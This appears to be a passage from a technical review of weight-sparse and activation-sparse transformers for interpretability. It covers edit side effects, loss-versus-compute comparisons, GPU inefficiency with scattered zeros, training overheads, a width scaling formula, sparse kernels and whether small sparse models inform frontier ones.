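*Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) directly compares how far the effects of an edit spread, but in models whose weights came from programs written by language models. The researchers removed one line at a time, rebuilt the model and counted how many test answers changed. Removing a line changed an average of 0.5 to 1.8 answers in models built from sparse tables, compared with 10.8 and 20.3 in two Transformers. Some of this gap comes from the Transformers' design. The second Transformer drew all its vector codes from a single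 random sequence, so removing one line changed almost every weight.

Even the sparse tables had a few lines with wide effects. In the model where editing a line changed 1.8 answers on average, editing two lines that linked words to concepts changed 23 and 30 answers. Excluding those two lines, the average was 0.5. A model can therefore be easy to edit in most places and still have a few shared parts where a small change disrupts many answers.

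The Sparse Transformer would be a good place to start a proper comparison, because Korznikov and colleagues have released both the sparse model and a dense one with the same loss. Researchers could write a list of edits, such as making hungry characters look for somewhere to sleep, and try each edit on both models in four ways: changing only the units they had located, changing the same number of random units, using ROME, and using ordinary fine-tuning.

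Researchers should adjust the strength of each edit until it works on, say, 90 per cent of new prompts, since an edit that barely works will usually have few side effects. They could then test paraphrases and consequences of the edit, and measure how much the model's predictions change on ordinary stories. An average over all text can hide a large change. For example, a KL divergence of 2 on one token in 1,000 and none elsewhere averages only 0.002. The test should therefore include stories chosen because they activate the edited units for reasons unrelated to the edit.

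The case for sparsity would be strong if edits to located units had fewer side effects in the sparse model than any method had in the dense one. If ordinary fine-tuning did just as well in both, easier interpretation would bring little practical benefit for editing. The comparison should also include a dense model with 8,192 neurons per layer, because extra width alone might reduce overlap. The researchers would need to train new copies with different random seeds, since all the released models share the same seed. To test sparse weights in the same way, they would need a dense counterpart to one of Gao and colleagues' models. They should try both edits that keep the zero weights at zero and edits that make them nonzero.

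## What does sparsity cost in performance and computation?

A fair editing test would compare a sparse model with a dense one of equal loss. Researchers could instead match the two models on total weights, on nonzero weights or on computation, and each choice can change which one looks better. Consider two invented models:

| | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Total weights | 10 million | 1 billion |
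| Nonzero weights | 10 million | 5 million |
| Multiplications per token, including by zero | 10 million | 1 billion |
| Loss | 1.30 | 1.30 |

The sparse model reaches the same loss as the dense model with half as many nonzero weights. But it has a billion weights in total, and a dense model of that size should have a far lower loss. When a sparse and a dense model have equal loss, they can be compared by the size of their circuits. At equal compute, the dense model performs much better, because ordinary hardware also spends compute multiplying by the sparse model's zeros.

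Comparing models at equal loss is a sensible way to test whether sparsity makes them more readable, since a weaker model might be simpler anyway. Gao and colleagues found a 16-fold difference in circuit size this way, but their comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the sparse model.

Two models with equal loss can still differ in what they can do. Takahashi and colleagues trained a TopK model with 2,048 residual channels that matched a dense model half as wide on held-out text. Their other tests gave mixed results, shown here for models with 24 layers:

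| Test | Dense, 1,024 channels | TopK, 2,048 channels | Dense, 2,048 channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, held-out text | 11.76 | 11.63 | 9.33 |
| Perplexity, Wikipedia articles | 15.99 | 21.98 | 11.73 |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 31.6% | 35.1% | 38.8% |
| School science (ARC-Easy) | 56.3% | 32.6% | 64.1% |
| Likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 32.1% | 27.9% | 37.5% |

The TopK model was better than the narrower dense model at finishing passages but much worse at science questions. It scored 31 percentage points lower on ARC-Easy than the dense model of equal width, although Takahashi and colleagues describe the differences at this size as just a few points. Comparisons of models matched on loss should therefore also include tests of ability.

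### Trading loss for smaller circuits

Gao and colleagues plotted each weight-sparse model by its pretraining loss and the average number of edges in its circuits. The best models form a frontier along which lower loss requires larger circuits. Allowing fewer nonzero weights while keeping the total number of weights fixed raised loss but shrank the circuits. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights reduced both loss and circuit size.

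Width helps because a wider model has more positions for the same number of connections. There are 120 ways to place three connections in 10 positions, and 161,700 ways to place them in 100. The wider model can still do anything the narrower one could, with the new positions set to zero. It also has fewer connections per neuron, which should make each neuron easier to explain.

Training on more text, by contrast, lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

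Making models wider has not solved the problem at larger scales either. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, and Barez and colleagues still describe this as a challenge in their 2026 survey. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, though nobody knows how many nonzero parameters a sparse model of similar ability would need.

Leaving some parts dense may help. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that Drori's short-story model, which combines a sparse core with a dense output matrix, achieved a better trade-off than fully sparse training. The bigram table in Gao's models also lowered the loss, and Takahashi's models did better with two dense layers at the end. A dense part with a simple function, such as the bigram table, makes a model only slightly harder to read, but two dense transformer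 layers sacrifice more readability.

### Why scattered zeros waste a graphics processor

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. If a dense model took one day to train, a comparable sparse model would take between about three months and nearly three years on the same machine.

Much of the penalty comes from how graphics processors multiply matrices. Most of their speed comes from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. The processor copies a block from main memory to a small, fast memory nearby, multiplies it, and moves on to the next. This works well when the numbers are stored next to each other and nearly all are nonzero.

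Suppose 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero and the processor works on blocks of 128 by 256 weights. Each block has 32,768 weights, of which about 33 are nonzero. Almost no block is empty, so the processor can skip almost none of them, and nearly all of its multiplications are by zero.

The processor also has general-purpose units, called CUDA cores, that can pick out individual weights. On Nvidia's H100, these and the other general-purpose units perform about 60 trillion operations a second, compared with about 989 trillion for the Tensor Cores. Based on that ratio alone, the general-purpose units should be faster once fewer than about 6 per cent of the weights are nonzero. Gao and colleagues found that they were faster only below 1 per cent, presumably because finding and fetching scattered numbers also takes time.

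More regular patterns of zeros let the Tensor Cores skip some of the work. Under 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four consecutive weights must be zero, and recent processors can then multiply up to twice as fast. Gao and colleagues generally got a smaller speedup when they tried it. A matrix in which 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero already fits the pattern almost everywhere, but the hardware still skips at most half the work, even though 99.9 per cent of it is unnecessary.

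Block sparsity could save much more by making whole blocks of weights zero. At the same density, scattered weights would leave about 77 per cent of 16-by-16 blocks empty by chance, though such small blocks use the hardware less efficiently. Training could empty more blocks by pushing the nonzero weights together. But the 16 neurons in a full block would all read from the same 16 channels, which brings back some of the tangled connections that sparse weights were meant to remove. Gao and colleagues are more interested in combining sparse weights with a mixture of experts, where the router could skip whole experts while the weights inside each one stayed scattered.

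They doubt that better chips would close the gap. A chip built for scattered weights would need wiring to carry each weight to its own arithmetic unit, which would take up space that a dense chip can use for more arithmetic. The argument is convincing about how many operations a chip can do per second, but it leaves open how many operations a sparse model needs to reach a given loss. A model that needed far fewer could make up for a slower chip.

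### Training is harder to speed up than running

Software that skipped every zero weight would still leave a lot of dense computation during training. Each layer requires three large multiplications. One computes the layer's output, another passes the error signal back to the previous layer, and the third computes how each weight should change. The first two involve the sparse weight matrix, but the third multiplies two sets of activations and produces a value for every weight, including the zeros. Even if the first two took no time, training would be at most about three times as fast.

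Training uses these extra values to decide which weights to keep, including any zeroed weights that should become nonzero again. Gao and colleagues think it may be possible to approximate this choice or spread the computation over many steps.

AdamW also keeps two running averages for each weight, including those set to zero. The researchers tried storing only the most important averages, but this noticeably worsened training. Finding the largest weights also took significant time, because the standard software sorts them. They found it much faster to guess a cut-off, count how many values exceeded it, and adjust the guess until the count was right.

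Starting with a dense model adds computation. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100 per cent to 0.1 per cent over the first half of training, it averages about 25 per cent over the run. Even software that skipped every zero weight could then avoid only about three-quarters of the multiplications by weights. Gao and colleagues also tried reducing the share within the first few steps, and some of these schedules ended with a similar loss, so the extra computation may be avoidable.

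Some of the extra computation comes from the training method and code rather than the chips. Many neurons stop firing during training but still use computation, and the researchers suspect that their method searches the possible arrangements of connections inefficiently. They also chose to make their code easy to change rather than fast. The estimate of 100 to 1,000 times more computation therefore applies to their current method, and better engineering could reduce it. They consider the individual problems tractable but doubt they could scale up drastically without solving them.

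### How much width do sparse activations need?

Limiting activations is cheaper. Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of their 35 small models:

loss = 1.696 × M^−0.038 × K^−0.015,

where M is the number of neurons per layer divided by the number of residual channels, and K is the number of neurons that can be active at once. Both exponents are negative, so the loss falls as either number grows.

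Cutting K from 64 to 8 multiplies the loss by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this increase, M must grow by a factor of

8^(0.015/0.038) ≈ 2.3.

A layer with 1,000 neurons would therefore need about 2,300. Combining the ends of the 95 per cent intervals for the two exponents gives a range of about 1.9 to 3.0 times as many neurons.

This increase in width seems modest because it only compares one sparse model with a sparser one. The dense model that matched the Sparse Transformer's loss needed only an eighth of its width (M = 4, compared with M = 32). The two figures are consistent. If all 1,024 neurons in the dense model count as active, reducing K from 1,024 to 8 should require about 6.8 times the width, close to the eightfold difference between the actual models.

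The extra neurons also add computation, because the model must calculate every neuron's input to find the eight largest. For each token, an MLP layer in the dense model needs about 0.5 million multiplications. The sparse layer needs about 2.1 million, nearly all of them to choose which neurons fire. At equal loss, the sparse layer does about four times as much arithmetic as the dense one, even if software skips the inactive neurons afterwards.

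Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixtures of experts routinely expand effective width by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in computation. These models save computation because a small router selects the experts before any of their neurons run. The Sparse Transformer would need a similar mechanism, which might miss some of the neurons that would have been most active.

The formula explains 94 per cent of the variation in loss among the models, but the effects in question are so small that its errors still matter. It predicts a loss of about 1.44 for the main sparse model, whose actual loss was 1.466. That error is more than half of the predicted increase in loss from cutting K from 64 to 8 at this width. The formula is also based on a single family of small models trained on children's stories, and it is unknown whether a large model trained on varied text would follow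 it.

### Faster software for sparse activations

Engineers have recently made more progress with sparse activations than with sparse weights. Cetin and colleagues at Sakana AI and Nvidia wrote new kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations on a graphics processor. Existing sparse kernels often ran slower than dense ones despite doing less arithmetic.

Part of the trouble is packing the data. An older format stores only the nonzero values in each row and their positions, so the row (0, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0) becomes the values 3 and 2 and the positions 2 and 7. The processor must gather the whole row to pack it this way, but different parts of the chip compute different pieces of the row and would have to wait for each other. Cetin and colleagues pack each piece separately as soon as it is ready. If each piece has four entries, the first part of the chip stores the 3 and the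 second stores the 2.

During training, a few tokens activate far more neurons than the rest. A format with enough room for these tokens would waste memory on all the others, so the researchers store most tokens compactly and move the unusually active ones to an ordinary dense table.

The table shows how the sparse models compared with dense models of the same size:

| Parameters | Speed of processing text | Energy per token | Training speed |
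|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
| 1 billion | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

The gains grew with model size. The largest model trained faster partly because the memory savings let it process more text at a time. Accuracy on the seven test tasks stayed within 0.3 percentage points of that of the dense models.

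These gains are useful, but small for layers in which more than 99 per cent of neurons are inactive. The models have gated MLP layers with three weight matrices. The model still has to use all of the matrix that determines which neurons are active, but it can skip almost all the work in the other two, which removes about two-thirds of the layer's arithmetic. If MLP layers account for 80 per cent of a model's arithmetic, as Cetin and colleagues report for larger models, this removes about half of the total. The 2-billion-parameter model took only 17 per cent less time per token, so other overheads offset much of the theoretical saving.

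They also describe an increase in loss of up to 2 per cent as negligible. On a loss of 2.5, that would be 0.05. By comparison, most pairs of SoLU and ordinary models differed in loss by no more than about 0.01 after the extra LayerNorm had recovered SoLU's lost performance. Converting the increase into an equivalent difference in model size, as the SoLU researchers did, would show how much it matters.

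Interpretability researchers have so far got little from this work. Cetin and colleagues did not examine what individual neurons respond to or look for circuits. Their kernels handle sparse activations, so they would not remove the computational overhead of Gao's scattered weights. The kernels would not fit the Sparse Transformer perfectly either. With ReLU, whether a neuron is active depends only on that neuron's input, but TopK compares all the neurons in a layer, so the separate parts of the chip would again have to wait for each other.

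Sharing some engineering could still help both groups. Inactive neurons are a problem in all three projects, and Cetin and colleagues have preliminary evidence that reducing their number improves very sparse models. They also suggest fine-tuning existing dense models to have sparse activations, which would avoid training from scratch. Draye and colleagues have already done this for attention, and propose combining their method with sparse weights or sparse experts.

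### Do these models matter if they never reach the frontier?

OpenAI calls weight-sparse training "a very ambitious bet", and Gao and colleagues do not expect it to produce frontier models. In their post announcing the work, they aim instead for a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, which they think could help greatly in developing a theory of cognition.

Such a model could be useful because transformers of different kinds and sizes may learn the same mechanisms. Biologists study fruit flies partly because much of what they find also holds for other animals, and Gao and colleagues likewise describe a series of sparse "model organisms". Someone who had catalogued the mechanisms in these models would know what to look for in a frontier model. The bracket-counting circuit is some evidence that mechanisms are shared, since dense models of similar ability also failed on long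 nested lists.

Researchers can also use small sparse models to test other interpretability methods, as Korznikov and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders. This use depends less on the assumption of shared mechanisms. A method that fails on a simple model with a known answer deserves less trust on a large one, though passing would not guarantee that it works there.

Part of the case against relying on these models is the compute needed to train them. If the current penalty held at GPT-3's level, training an interpretable model would take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as training a dense one. The superposition hypothesis suggests that some of this extra compute is unavoidable. It holds that a dense model approximates a much larger sparse network, in which case the untangled version of a frontier model has to be much larger than the frontier model itself.

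Even with unlimited compute, the resulting circuits might be unreadable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that complex behaviours in capable models would produce enormous circuits when every neuron and channel counts as a separate part. They hope automated tools could interpret these circuits, and that sparsity would give the tools simpler units to work with. But they accept that capable models may do some tasks in ways that have no simple description.

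Small sparse models may also use different mechanisms from large dense ones. A limit on connections favours mechanisms that need few of them, like averaging an opening-bracket signal over every token so far. A dense model isn't penalised for spreading a calculation over thousands of weights, and may have found a more accurate method that needs too many connections for a sparse model. The errors on long lists came from dense models about as capable as the sparse one, so they are poor evidence about models thousands of times larger.

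Researchers could investigate this disagreement experimentally with moderate resources. They could take a mechanism from a small sparse model, use it to predict specific errors, and check for those errors in increasingly large dense models. For bracket counting, the errors should depend on the share of opening brackets in the text, even after allowing for its length. If larger models stopped making the predicted errors, they might be using a different mechanism, or they might have added a correction to the old one. To find out which, researchers would have to look for the averaging step inside the dense models, perhaps with bridges like those that Gao and colleagues trained.
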